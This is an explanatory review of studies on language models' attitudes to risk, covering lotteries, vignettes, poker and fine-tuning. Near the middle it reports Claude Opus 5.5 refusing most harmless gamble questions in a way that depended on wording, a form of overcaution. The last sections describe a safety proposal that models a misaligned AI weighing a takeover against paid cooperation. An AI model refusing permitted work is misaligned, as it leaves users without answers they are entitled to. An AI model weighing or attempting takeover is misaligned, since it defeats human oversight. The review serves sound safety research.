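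GLM-5.2 is the oddest case. It is risk-neutral about a gamble for 20 tokens or nothing, yet it values the 400-dollar flip at about 65 dollars. Neither the size of the stake nor the unit fully explains this difference. GLM was already cautious when the flip was for 8 dollars or nothing, and its answers to the larger gambles were similar when the researchers repeated them in tokens. The two prompts also set up the choice differently, which may matter more for GLM than the stake or the unit.

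### When the tokens buy something

Telling models that their tokens had consequences mostly made them more cautious, but usually only slightly. Only two reliable shifts were larger than one step of the ladder, and both came from Opus 5 when the tokens determined how strongly someone would steer future responses towards helpfulness. Its certainty equivalent fell by 1.06 tokens when the responses were its own and by 1.18 when they were another AI's. Extra computing hardware had a weaker effect, lowering it by 0.51 and 0.89 tokens.

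None of these consequences affected GPT-5.6 Sol. Hardware and steering didn't affect Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it became 0.67 tokens more cautious when a human's tokens were worth money. Money hardly affected Opus 5, which was already cautious with a human's tokens. So the shifts were generally towards caution, but for each model other than Opus 5, the evidence is mostly a change in how often the model accepted a single offer.

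The effects of whom a model chooses for and whether money is attached can add up. When the models went from choosing for themselves with plain tokens to choosing for a human with money attached, the certainty equivalent fell by more than one token in Kimi, Opus 5, GLM and Gemini. It didn't change in GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Pensions and autonomy

The thirteen vignettes cover six decisions about human affairs, such as medicine and transport, and seven about an AI system's own resources or standing. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral in most vignettes. Opus 5 was the exception, with a risk premium of more than 20 percent of expected value in six. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached that level only in a vignette about a pension fund.

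In the pension story, the model manages the retirement savings of schoolteachers. One fund returns a guaranteed percentage each year for ten years, and the other has an even chance of returning either 12 percent every year or 2 percent every year. In one reply, Opus 5 calculated that a guaranteed 6 percent would multiply the money by 1.79 and that the risky fund would multiply it by 2.16 on average. It still chose the guaranteed return, because the pensions are fixed promises and a shortfall would hurt people who couldn't recover from it.

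A human fund manager might well make this reasoned case for caution. It also shows that risk neutrality is hard to define outside a simple lottery. The benchmark takes the risky fund's expected value to be 7 percent, the average of 12 and 2. But because high returns compound, an investor who cared only about the average final amount would need a guaranteed 8 percent to give up the risky fund. Some models made this longer calculation, and the researchers counted it separately from arithmetic mistakes.

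The AI stories raise a different problem. Opus 5 had its largest risk premium in a story about how many decisions in every hundred a model can make without human review. The model can take a guaranteed number or an even chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. In one reply, Opus 5 took a guaranteed 14 and explained that it didn't value independent decision-making for its own sake. When offered a guaranteed 34, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol both calculated the average and took the gamble.

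Opus 5 gave up 31 decisions to avoid uncertainty if its choice reflects risk aversion, but it gave up nothing it valued if it doesn't want extra autonomy or would rather have less. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate a model's attitude to risk from the value it places on more of the good at stake. This is a minor worry in most of their gambles, but it could explain the whole result here.

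The researchers combined the token and vignette results into a profile of each model. Because the stories differ in stakes and spread, they estimated what each model would do with a plain gamble of the same stakes and spread, then measured how far the story moved it from that baseline. Nine of the thirteen stories made Opus 5 more cautious than its baseline, most of all those about autonomy and influence. Sonnet 5 stayed at its baseline throughout, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro moved only in the pension story. No model was clearly risk-averse in some settings and clearly risk-acceptant in others.

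Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, was less cautious when a gamble came with a story than when it did not, and its choices with stories were close to risk-neutral. Its written reasoning suggests that this happened because the stories supplied a person and a purpose, so it no longer had to guess how cautious the decision-maker was.

All the models except Qwen3-8B average below neutral in these profiles. This is weak evidence of risk aversion in the models nearest to neutral. The profiles set neutrality at the exact expected value, so a model counts as slightly averse even if it takes the sure amount only when that amount equals the gamble's expected value.

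### The refusals of Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, often refused to answer. It refused every time the tokens were for itself, even if they had no consequences, and 69 percent of the time when they were for a human. In the vignettes it refused 70 percent of the questions about AI and 33 percent of those about human affairs. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused the same kinds of question in almost 36,000 calls.

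The refusals are poor evidence of more extreme risk aversion, which is how Mikaelson and colleagues describe them. A refusal isn't a choice of the sure amount, and it gives no certainty equivalent. In the autonomy story, Opus 5.5 refused 89 percent of the time when the prompt began with the gamble but only 1 percent when it began with the sure option. An aversion to the gamble shouldn't depend on the order of the options. As the researchers point out, the refusals look more like a reaction to wording, and Anthropic's safety filter gave no reason for them. They therefore offer little support for the suggestion that the best models are dividing into very cautious ones and persistently neutral ones.

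### Which models are stable

For four models, the researchers also measured how much the certainty equivalent varies when the prompt changes but the gamble stays the same. They rewrote the prompt for the same 20-token flip in many styles, including legal language and sports commentary. They also added sentences that shouldn't matter, such as a statement that a financial adviser would review the answer or that it was a Tuesday.

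The benchmark reports stability as a spread in tokens, so a *higher* number means a *less* stable model. Opus 5 is by far the least stable of the four models. When it answered the same prompt repeatedly, its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with 0.03 or less for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 (from xAI). The benchmark's text mistakenly calls Opus 5 "substantially more stable" than the others.

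Opus 5's certainty equivalent differed by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw all eleven sure amounts at once or one at a time, which is more than the difference between choosing for itself and choosing for a human. Changing the order of the two options shifted it by another 0.95 tokens. Neither change affected the other three models.

Opus 5's greater caution for humans may well be real, since the researchers compared the recipients under the same layout. But individual figures such as 7.98 might have been noticeably different under another layout.

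### From caution to calculation

Older models were more cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues gave the token gamble to fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, without letting them reason beyond the visible answer. The certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models changed less regularly. The "nano" models began at 8.97 and fell to 7.06 in the GPT-5.4 generation, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 10.02. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutral. The answers also became steadier over the generations, though again less regularly in the smaller models.

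The researchers think both trends may come from newer models' habit of simply calculating expected values. Rephrasing a question doesn't change the result of that calculation, but it might change a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

Marks and Vollberg separately tested nine models on gambles that included losses, which the benchmark leaves out. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 took the gamble in at least 94 percent of trials where it had the higher expected value, and in no more than 10 percent where it had the lower. People typically weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain, but the estimated weights for the nine models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. Llama 4 Maverick was again hard to classify, as it rarely gambled even when the gamble had the higher expected value.

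The benchmark's comparison of older and newer models in seven families supports the hypothesis, with a correction. The newer model chose the higher expected value more often in every family except GLM. But most of the older models could already calculate expected value. When they chose against it, they had usually calculated it correctly and then based their choice on the story instead. The newer models more often ignored the story. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35 percent in GPT-4o to 93 percent in GPT-5.6.

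These figures come from the models' written explanations, as classified by two other language models, and the explanations may not reflect what produced the choices. If they do, the models have changed more in how closely they follow their calculations than in what they can calculate. Like the older models, Opus 5 often states that the gamble has the higher expected value and then gives reasons to refuse it.

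Two results show the limits of the hypothesis. GPT-5.6 Sol follows expected value almost perfectly with 20 tokens but not with 10 million dollars, so it doesn't apply the rule everywhere. Models can also be stable without maximizing expected value. When a low outcome would trigger a stated disaster, such as a bridge closing, some models avoided the gamble however the researchers phrased the question. They seemed to follow a different rule, which was to avoid crossing the threshold for disaster.

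We can't describe GPT-4o as cautious or neutral without saying which test we mean, which is a reason to be careful about the older end of the trend. GPT-4o has the most cautious average of the older models in the benchmark, at 0.17 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. Yet in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* it valued an even chance of 100 dollars at exactly 50 dollars, and it matched expected value on nearly all of Tversky and Kahneman's other lotteries of this kind. Part of the difference may come from the stories in the benchmark, which shifted GPT-4o's results a good deal. GPT-4o may also have learned the standard answers to the lotteries, which are famous.

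### Risk at the poker table

Poker is a different test of risk attitudes, because players have to decide how much to risk without knowing the odds. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which each player holds two private cards and can bet any number of chips. Each player started a game with 1,000 chips.

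The researchers recorded *participation*, the share of hands in which a model voluntarily puts in chips before any shared cards appear, and *proactiveness*, the share in which it raises at that stage. They first filled all six seats with copies of one model for 30 sessions of 100 hands.

GPT-5.4 was the boldest, entering about 45 percent of hands and raising in about 21 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered only 18–23 percent of hands and raised in 6–15 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro came in between. Differences between models were larger than variation between sessions.

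When the six models played each other, four kept roughly the same style, while GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more cautious. GPT-5.4 won 31 percent of hands and Gemini 8 percent, though a player can win many small pots and still lose money overall.

The researchers next raised the compulsory bet, or big blind, in three steps from 10 chips to 200 while leaving the starting chips at 1,000. Most models entered and raised less often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the most, with its participation falling by almost 5 percentage points at each step. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising, and Gemini hardly changed. Giving a single player fewer chips also made most models more cautious. None made the desperate bets that might be expected of a player who is nearly out of chips.

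These rates are harder to interpret than a certainty equivalent. Whether entering a hand is a good bet depends on the cards and on how the others play, so a model that folds often may be risk-averse or may have correctly judged its cards to be weak. The best strategy also changes when the compulsory bet is large compared with a player's chips, so even a model that cared only about its expected winnings would change its play.

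Rong et al. and Mikaelson et al. both found that models differ from one another in repeatable ways and that most become more cautious as the stakes rise. In both studies, some models barely reacted to changes that strongly affected other models.

The two studies rank models differently, and they share only GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is little basis for a combined ranking. In the token gamble, DeepSeek is risk-neutral, and GPT-5.4 falls between two full-size OpenAI models that scored 9.29 and 9.49. In poker, GPT-5.4 enters about twice as many hands as DeepSeek. Two models can therefore look nearly the same in a lottery with stated odds but play very differently when they have to judge the odds themselves.

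Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate judging a risk from deciding how to act on it. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone, sorted patients by urgency and invested money. In each task they first reported how risky the situation seemed and then chose how boldly to act, so the researchers could compare how boldly different models acted when they perceived the same level of danger.

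Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks, and they spanned a narrower range than the human participants. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. With Grok 4 included, the ranking in the drone task had only a weak and statistically unreliable correlation with the other two. Relative caution seems to carry over across tasks for most of these models, but six is a small sample, and the rankings agree perfectly only when Grok 4 is left out.

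## Whether training produces the attitude

GPT-5.6 is closer to risk neutrality than GPT-4.1, but we can't tell why from this comparison, because OpenAI may have changed model size, training text and post-training between the two. A better test compares models that share a base model but differ in their later training.

Three parts of a model's training might explain its default attitude, the one it shows without instructions about risk. Pretraining text includes much about how people gamble, insure and invest, and a model might learn to imitate their caution. Post-training for helpfulness and harmlessness might teach a general caution that extends to choices about money. Training on mathematical problems might instead lead a model to calculate expected values and choose the option with the larger one.

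### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* compares base and instruction-tuned versions of two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B from Meta and Qwen2.5 7B from Alibaba. The researchers first gave them the Grable–Lytton scale, a questionnaire of 13 multiple-choice items about personal finance. One item offers a choice of 1,000 dollars, a 50 percent chance of 5,000, a 25 percent chance of 10,000 or a 5 percent chance of 100,000. Riskier answers score more points. The models answered under three prompts: one neutral, one encouraging risk-taking and one encouraging caution.

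The models also chose between randomly generated lotteries. The researchers fitted many kinds of utility curve to these choices and checked how often the best curve predicted choices it hadn't been fitted to.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Risk-taking prompt | Cautious prompt | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
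| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60% |

Under the neutral prompt, the instruction-tuned models score lower than their base models, by about 2 points for Llama and 4 for Qwen. Every model scores in the questionnaire's "average" band. By this measure, post-training made both models slightly more cautious.

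Post-training had a larger effect on how well a utility curve describes the models' choices. A fitted curve that predicts 70 percent of choices between two lotteries does poorly, since guessing would predict about half. The curve for the instruction-tuned Llama predicts 94 percent. The base models may therefore have had a less consistent attitude to risk. Their average questionnaire scores are weak evidence that pretraining gave them a moderate attitude, because a model that answered at random would also score near the middle.

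The paper also concludes that models trained with RLHF fit utility curves worse than instruction-tuned models do. But no two models in the table differ only in RLHF, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

### A famous game with an infinite expected value

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the St. Petersburg game. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. The chance of stopping at toss n is 1 in 2^n and the prize is 2^n dollars, so each toss adds 1 dollar to the expected value. The expected value is therefore infinite, yet people offer only small amounts to play. A concave utility curve can explain this. With power utility and r = 0.5, for example, the game is worth about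 5.83 dollars.

Most of the 28 models that Huang and colleagues tested also made small offers. The median was 20 dollars at a temperature of 0 and 10 dollars at 0.7. The researchers also capped the game at 20 tosses, with a payout of 2^20 dollars if heads never comes up, which makes its expected value exactly 21 dollars. Most models offered exactly 21 dollars for the capped game, so their small offers in the uncapped game may not reflect risk aversion.

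At a temperature of 0.7, at least a dozen models offered 10 dollars or less for the original game but bid according to the arithmetic of the capped one. A utility curve can't explain both bids. The original game always pays at least as much as the capped one, so anyone who would pay 21 dollars for the capped game should pay at least 21 for the original. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model may bid low because it has learned that reasonable human answers to such questions are small numbers. The apparent caution in this game would then come from pretraining text, though the experiment doesn't test that directly.

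One study of instruction tuning compared three pairs of Qwen3 models. Each pair answered eight versions of the game under two prompts, which gives 48 comparisons.

| Temperature | Lower bid after tuning | Same bid | Higher bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 18 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 18 | 10 |

Instruction tuning lowered bids more often than it raised them, which agrees with the small drop in questionnaire scores. But the 48 comparisons come from only three pairs in one model family, and they aren't independent. In one pair, the apparent base model lacks the "Base" label that the other two carry, so it may already be post-trained. The counts also don't measure how far the bids fell. A lower bid doesn't always mean more risk aversion either, since a model that drops from an unreasonably high bid to 21 dollars in the capped game has become risk-neutral.

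The sample is narrow partly because Huang and colleagues excluded models that couldn't calculate the expected value of the original game. This removed nine other pairs, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. The remaining pairs therefore can't show how instruction tuning affects models that are worse at this calculation. Huang and colleagues say their experiments don't identify the source of the behaviour.

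### Fine-tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

Ouyang and colleagues tested the second explanation more directly by changing the training themselves. They fine-tuned five models on 178 questions, each with a good and a bad answer. In one example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the good answer declines to help. The questions were split about evenly among harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty.

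Their main case was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which began with few safeguards. It chose the good answer about half the time before fine-tuning, and at least 95 percent of the time in all three categories afterwards. They also trained versions on only one category each and gave each version several risk tasks 100 times.

| Version of Mistral | Own willingness to take risks (0–10) | Dollars bet out of 10 | Lottery chosen (1 safest, 6 riskiest) | Investment in shares (0–10) |
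|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.28 | 5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 6.27 | 3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpful | 7.02 | 4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 6.03 | 3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 4.05 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

The version trained on all three categories became more cautious in every task. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the amount it could bet to 100 or 1,000 dollars, it bet nothing. They estimate that, across the five models, a 10 percent rise in the ethics score reduces risk-taking by 2 to 8 percent, depending on the task.

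The versions trained on only one category are less consistent. The helpful and honest versions both invested more in shares than the starting model, but chose safer lotteries. The harmless version was more cautious than the starting model in most tasks, though usually only slightly. These results don't suggest that training on each kind of good behaviour separately makes a model more risk-averse. They also count against the idea that the models simply picked up the word "risk" from the training examples, because the helpfulness and honesty examples don't contain it.

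The results also leave unclear whether the combined version was averse to risk or had become stuck on certain answers. In the lottery task, it chose the second-safest option all 100 times. In the betting task, it bet nothing whether the prompt called it risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as a lasting aversion to risk. But the honest version bet slightly more when told to be risk-averse than when told to be risk-loving, which looks more like a failure to follow the instruction. Fine-tuning also cut Mistral's score on a sentiment-recognition test from 70 percent to 17 percent. However, it changed most other abilities less and left sentiment scores in the other four models largely unchanged.

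The betting task is ambiguous too. A bet has a 67 percent chance of losing the stake and a 33 percent chance of winning "two and a half times the amount you bet". If the winnings come on top of the returned stake, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral model would bet everything. If the winnings include the stake, each dollar bet loses 17.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral model would bet nothing. Fine-tuning could have changed how the model interprets the offer.

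In another test, the models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and predicted whether the companies would raise their capital spending. On a scale from −1 to 1, the starting model averaged 0.124 and the combined version averaged 0.001. Ouyang and colleagues call these forecasts overly cautious. But zero on this scale can mean that spending will stay the same or that the transcript contains no relevant information. A model that had started giving noncommittal answers would score close to zero without being averse to risk.

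The estimate of 2 to 8 percent pools 500 answers from each model, but each of the five models has only one value for the change in ethics score. Mistral had the largest gain in ethics score and one of the largest drops in risk-taking, so it strongly influences the slope. GPT-4o began with high ethics scores, which fell slightly in two of the three categories after fine-tuning, and its risk-taking hardly changed. A stronger test would compare these models with copies fine-tuned on 178 neutral examples, to separate the effect of the ethical content from that of fine-tuning on a small set.

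*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) measures the effect of a little extra training on finished assistants, so it doesn't show what companies' own harmlessness training did to a base model. The paper originally described the model it fine-tuned as "Mistral 7B v0.1", which suggests a base model, but the later version names the Instruct model. The other four models had also already gone through post-training.

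Even the starting model's attitude is uncertain. Ouyang and colleagues asked it to label its own attitude and reported two different results. In their survey of 50 models, 54 percent of its answers were risk-neutral, but in the fine-tuning experiment, 54 out of 100 were risk-loving and none were risk-neutral. The discrepancy may be a labelling error, and it doesn't affect the scores in the table above.

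They also compared the 50 models' risk-taking with an outside ranking of their safety. Models ranked as safer tended to be more cautious, but the ranking explained less than a tenth of the variation in the two tasks they highlight, so most of the differences between models must have other sources.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people in the United States the same gambles. They built them from three pairs of options:

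| Option A | Expected value | Option B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 33.00 | 34% chance of 96 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 for certain | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 0.70 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.80 |

Each pair also appeared as a choice between losses. Some questions stated the odds, while others gave only a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option, from which respondents had to judge the odds. Ge and colleagues also swapped the order of the options and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. These variations produced 324 questions, 36 with stated odds and 288 with past payoffs, and they asked each model every question 10 times.

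They then measured how closely each model's choices followed those of the people and those of an imaginary agent that always maximizes expected value. The seven closed or frontier models fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with the expected-value agent's at 0.86 to 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues call *conversational models*.

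Neither group behaved much like the people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. The people's correlation with the expected-value agent was 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. If models had simply absorbed human risk attitudes from text, we might expect a closer match, though that text also includes textbooks that explain expected value.

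The groups also differed in consistency. Reasoning models made nearly the same choices whichever option came first and whether the gamble involved gains or losses, while both factors strongly affected the conversational models' choices. The people were more like the reasoning models in this respect.

When given a list of past payoffs instead of stated odds, every frontier model moved away from expected value and became somewhat more like the people. Ge and colleagues call the difference between choices in the two formats the *description-history gap*. It was moderate for the frontier reasoning models and very large for the conversational ones. The people, by contrast, came closer to expected value when they saw past payoffs.

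The split between the groups is unlikely to come from random variation in the models' answers, since it persisted when Ge and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data. But resampling doesn't show whether the split would hold for other gambles, and this study used only three basic pairs.

### What mathematical training changes

Ge and colleagues looked for the source of the split by comparing pairs of open-weight models of the same size and family. The second model in each pair below had more training in mathematical or other step-by-step reasoning.

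They summarised the choices with a power curve combined with probability weighting. The exponent means the same as r, so the curve is concave when the exponent is below 1. A second parameter, which they call *decisiveness*, measures how reliably the model picks the option with the higher fitted utility. Choices are almost random when decisiveness is near zero. The researchers capped it at 1,000.

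| Model | Exponent, stated odds | Decisiveness for gains, stated odds | Decisiveness for gains, past payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.84 | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.85 | 1,000 | 7 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 0.94 | 56 | 17 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 0.87 | 726 | 668 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.88 | 215 | 4.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 1.33 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When the odds are stated, the reasoning model in each of the three pairs chooses the option with the higher expected value almost every time, while the conversational model does so much less reliably. Reasoning training does not mainly straighten a curved utility function, since the exponent hardly changes between the two Qwen2.5 models and falls slightly in Qwen3.

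Three pairs of gambles can't measure curvature precisely enough to show that Olmo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Its exponent rises from 0.88 to 1.33, and a value above 1 would normally mean risk acceptance. But the fitted values for Olmo 3 7B Think and Qwen3 30B Thinking, including their probability weights, predict that both models choose the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs, even though their exponents are on opposite sides of 1. The estimates also depend heavily on the formula, since the exponent for people is 0.87 under this one and 0.04 under a more standard version of prospect theory.

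The effect of reasoning training is less reliable when the models see only past payoffs. Qwen3 Thinking and Olmo Think remain decisive, but Qwen2.5-Math drops from 1,000 to 7. Training that makes a model follow stated odds may therefore have much less effect when the model has to estimate the odds itself.

Olmo's developers also released checkpoints from intermediate stages of post-training, so Ge and colleagues could see when the difference appeared. Both 7B versions were trained first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with rewards for answers that a program could check. When the odds were stated, the Think version had already reached the cap for decisiveness after the first stage. The Instruct version's decisiveness was 309 after the first stage, 320 after the second and 215 after the third. The second stage therefore had little effect on either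 model's choices, which counts against the idea that training on preferred answers is a major source of the default attitude.

That result also depends on the format. With past payoffs, the Think version's decisiveness for gains jumped from about 22 to 1,000 at the training stage that used better and worse answers. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of this stage across the Olmo models, but it evidently matters sometimes.

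They suggest that the first stage, training on example answers, may account for the difference between reasoning models and conversational ones. However, the Instruct version started its first stage from a Think version that had already completed that stage, so it had already learned from the reasoning examples. Further training on other examples then made it less consistent. Reasoning training alone can't explain the difference if later training can undo much of its effect.

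Another possibility is that the reasoning models do better because they can calculate both expected values before choosing, even when the prompt asks for only "A" or "B" as the reply. The conversational models usually couldn't, because even the prompts that requested an explanation asked for the choice first. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the effect of this order. Testing the same reasoning model on these gambles with and without reasoning would help separate the effect of its training from the effect of the calculation.

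*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* seems to contradict the results of Ge and colleagues. Its reasoning model, a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, was the least predictable of the six models. This may be partly because many of the paper's lottery pairs had equal expected values. A model that chooses only by expected value has no basis for choosing between the options in such a pair, so its choices might look random whatever curve is fitted to them. Ge and colleagues used only pairs with different expected values, where such a model is perfectly predictable.

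### Which explanation has the best evidence

Reasoning training has the best support of the three. In all three of Ge and colleagues' pairs, the reasoning version was much more consistent with stated odds, and reasoning and non-reasoning models from several companies differed in the same way. Reasoning training explains why some models follow expected value so closely, but not why others are cautious. It also can't account for Claude Opus 5, which often calculates correctly that a gamble has the higher expected value and then declines it.

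The evidence that harmlessness and helpfulness training causes caution is weaker. Ouyang and colleagues showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model choose safer options, and comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models also suggest that training increases caution. But the effects in those comparisons are small or uneven, and the fine-tuning experiment may have partly measured a loss of flexibility.

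The effect of human text on models' risk attitudes is almost untested, because the two model versions in each comparison usually share most or all of their pretraining. A direct test would compare base models trained on different text, for example with and without discussions of gambling and investment. The St. Petersburg results suggest that models can repeat a cautious answer without having a cautious utility curve, but they don't show how much of a model's default risk attitude comes from human text.

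### Why a trained attitude can still move

Even if training produces a default attitude, a prompt may still change it. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* found that instruction tuning made the models' risk attitudes easier to change with a prompt. The gap between Llama's scores under the risk-taking and cautious prompts was about 10 points in the base model and 27 in the instruction-tuned one. For Qwen, the gap rose from 20 points to 29. Tuning lowered the scores under the neutral prompt by only 2 to 4 points, so its main effect was on how strongly the models followed instructions about risk.

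Ouyang and colleagues found the opposite in their fine-tuned Mistral, which did not follow such instructions in the betting task. The prompt still affected how the model described itself. It rated its willingness to take risks at 6.22 out of 10 when the prompt called it risk-loving and 4.08 when the prompt called it risk-averse.

Asking a model to take a human's perspective can also change its bid. Huang and colleagues added the words "Imagine you are a human" to the St. Petersburg question and its variants. At a temperature of 0, this lowered the bid in 32 of 140 comparisons and raised it in 22. When the models first had to calculate the game's expected value, the same words lowered the bid in 59 comparisons. Without those words, 23 of the 28 models still bid a finite amount for the original game after calculating its expected value, which is infinite.

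The reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested were the most stable, but mainly when the prompt changed in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. This doesn't show that they would ignore an instruction to be cautious. Two of them, Qwen3 30B Thinking and Olmo 3 32B Think, made much the same choices when asked for a one-sentence explanation, but their choices changed significantly when the prompt asked for a mathematical one.

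## Training a chosen risk attitude into a model

Training can change a model's attitude to risk as a side effect, but developers may also want to choose that attitude. Buchanan and Foster give a commercial reason: someone who lets a model invest her money will usually want it to share her tolerance for risk. Another reason is safety. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose making AI systems risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. They argue that people could then get even a dangerous system to cooperate for a small payment.

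### A likely payment or a risky takeover

Thornley and MacAskill imagine a *misaligned* AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If it starts making them openly, people will shut it down or retrain it, so it has little to lose by trying to seize control of the world. Thornley and MacAskill propose paying the AI for its work and, after some vetting, letting it spend the money as it likes, so that it has something to lose.

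People would have to offer a risk-neutral AI far too much to keep it from attempting a takeover. Suppose the AI wants paperclips and can always make twice as many with twice the resources. If it thinks a takeover has a 50 percent chance of success, it will refuse any offer worth less than half the universe. If it also sees only a 51 percent chance that people will keep their promise, they would have to promise it about 98 percent of the universe. It would have good reason to doubt such an offer, and if people did hand over that much, it would be well placed to seize the rest.

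A sufficiently risk-averse AI would settle for far less, even if it still wanted to make paperclips, because extra resources beyond a certain amount would hardly matter to it. The proposal is meant as a failsafe for when developers try and fail to give an AI the right goals.

### The curve they recommend

Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with the utility function

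u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the agent's wealth in dollars and α is its coefficient of risk aversion. In their main example, α is 0.01 per dollar. Utility is then 0 at zero dollars, 0.63 at 100 and 0.99 at 500, and it never quite reaches 1.

The certainty equivalent of a lottery under CARA is −(1/α) × ln(E), where E is the probability-weighted average of e^(−αx) over the payoffs x. For an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, with α = 0.01, E is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 × 1, or 0.684. The certainty equivalent is −100 × ln(0.684), which is about 38 dollars. The agent would therefore take a sure 39 dollars over the lottery, while a risk-neutral agent would refuse any sure amount below 50 dollars.

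Extra wealth multiplies every term in E by the same factor, so it never changes a CARA agent's choices. Developers can therefore tell whether a choice fits the target without knowing what the AI already owns or expects to earn.

The curve also has a ceiling, at a utility of 1. With α at 0.01, an even chance of any prize, however large, is worth less than a guaranteed 70 dollars. If a takeover attempt has a 50 percent chance of success and failure leaves the AI with nothing, the attempt has an expected utility of at most 0.5. If the AI sees a 51 percent chance that people will really pay it x dollars for cooperating, cooperation has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which is above 0.5 once x reaches 394 dollars.

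A payment of 394 dollars, spread over time at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, comes to about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill would pay every running copy of the model, in case the copies don't care about each other's income, and would give each one many times the minimum as a margin for error. The payment works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in a takeover.

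A much weaker aversion might also be enough. With α at 0.000001, the AI would value a 50% chance of 2,001 dollars at almost exactly 1,000 dollars, so it would look risk-neutral in most lottery tests. But it would give up the same takeover attempt for about 3.94 million dollars. A test with ordinary sums can therefore miss an aversion that would strongly affect the AI's choices at the highest stakes.

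Setting the coefficient α too high causes a different problem. An AI with α at 0.1 would rather steal 10 dollars with a 99 percent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of 394 dollars. With α at 0.01, it would cooperate.

Current models are much less risk-averse than the main example requires. The four frontier models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested at large stakes valued a coin flip between $5 million and $15 million at $7.6 million or more. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would value it at $5,000,069.

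### Fine-tuning towards a number

Buchanan and Foster tried to give Llama 3.1 (8B) a precise attitude to risk in their portfolio task. They chose two target values for β, their measure of risk aversion in the formula V = μ − βR. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the utility gap implied by the target β and multiplied it by κ to get a target gap between the logits for "A" and "B". They trained the model to reduce the squared difference between its logit gap and the target gap.

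Suppose one portfolio has 5 more points of expected return than another and 875 more units of R. With a target β of 0.0045, the riskier portfolio's utility is higher by 5 − 0.0045 × 875, or about 1.06. With a target of 0.0001, it is higher by about 4.91. If κ is 1, a model trained to the first target should choose the riskier portfolio with odds of about 3 to 1, and a model trained to the second with odds of about 136 to 1.

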